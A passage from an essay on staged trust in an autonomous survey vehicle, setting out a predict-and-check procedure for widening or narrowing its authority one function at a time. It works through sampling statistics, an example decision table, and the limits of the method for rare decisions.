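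Suppose the survey vehicle gets the second grade for telling wreckage from boulders. A team following Johnson and Bradshaw would ask who could help it, whereas a team focused on trust might ask how to make the operators comfortable with that grade. People can help by reviewing pictures of the doubtful contacts at the next window. The operators then need to trust the vehicle only to identify which contacts are doubtful, and they can test that by checking a random sample of the rest.

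Interdependence cannot entirely replace trust on a three-week mission, because help arrives only once a day and the operators have to depend on the vehicle for everything that cannot wait until the next window. But Johnson and Bradshaw's approach and trust satisficing lead to much the same advice here, which is to reduce the number of things the team has to take on trust.

### Widening authority one mission at a time

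The Naval Research Advisory Committee suggested testing that starts under full human control and reduces supervision as the system earns trust. A survey team could do this over successive missions, for one function at a time:

1. **Predict.** Choose a function, such as labelling boulders. Before launch, each operator writes down how often the vehicle will be right, and the team agrees what result would widen or narrow its authority.
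2. **Send.** Run the mission with the present authority. Where the vehicle may not yet act alone, have it record what it would have done.
3. **Compare.** Check a random sample of its decisions, with its own labels hidden, and note how hard each case was. Set the results beside the predictions.
4. **Widen or narrow.** Apply the agreed rule to that function only, and write the change into the next order.

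Written predictions reveal the operators' errors as well as the vehicle's. An operator who expected 80 per cent and sees 97 has been trusting the vehicle too little. High stakes made Shaw's participants step in more often, and agreeing the rule beforehand also guards against that.

Suppose the team will let the vehicle label boulders without review if it is right at least 95 per cent of the time. The team checks 93 boulder labels at random, which takes under five hours at three minutes each, and stops reviewing labels if no more than one is wrong. A vehicle that was right only 95 per cent of the time would have just under a 5 per cent chance of passing this test. But a good vehicle, right 98 per cent of the time, would have only a 44 per cent chance. Checking 181 labels and allowing four errors raises the good vehicle's chance to 70 per cent, but takes about nine hours. The team has to fix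 the number of checks in advance, because if it keeps checking until the vehicle passes, a poor vehicle will eventually pass.

After one mission, the decisions might look like this:

| Function | Prediction | Result | Next mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling boulders | At most 1 error in 93 | 1 error | Widen: the vehicle settles these alone, and people check a random sample |
| Labelling wreckage on stony ground | 8 right out of 10 | 5 right | Narrow: the vehicle sends every case to the team |
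| Slowing down to save energy | Slows down and keeps the corridor | Did so, once | Hold: replay 20 other energy faults in the simulator |
| Giving up a goal | Never proposes it | Never proposed it | Hold: no evidence either way |

Five right out of ten is a small sample, but a vehicle whose true accuracy was 80 per cent would get five or fewer right only about 3 per cent of the time. Narrowing also takes the team only a few minutes at each window.

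The method works less well for rare decisions, as the lower rows show. The vehicle labels hundreds of boulders on every mission, so its authority over boulder labels can widen quickly. It may have to decide whether to abandon the corridor only once in ten missions, and no team will collect 93 of those decisions. For rare decisions, the team has to rely on simulated cases and the vehicle's record of what it would have done, and the team may reasonably keep the final say for years.

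A good record also applies only to a particular vehicle in particular conditions. After a software update, a new sonar or a move to different waters, the affected functions should go back a step. The Defense Science Board suggested giving operators a machine's training history, much as colleagues use a soldier's service record and rank to judge what to expect. For the survey vehicle, that history could be the predictions, results and changes of authority from every mission, kept where the next duty officer can read them.
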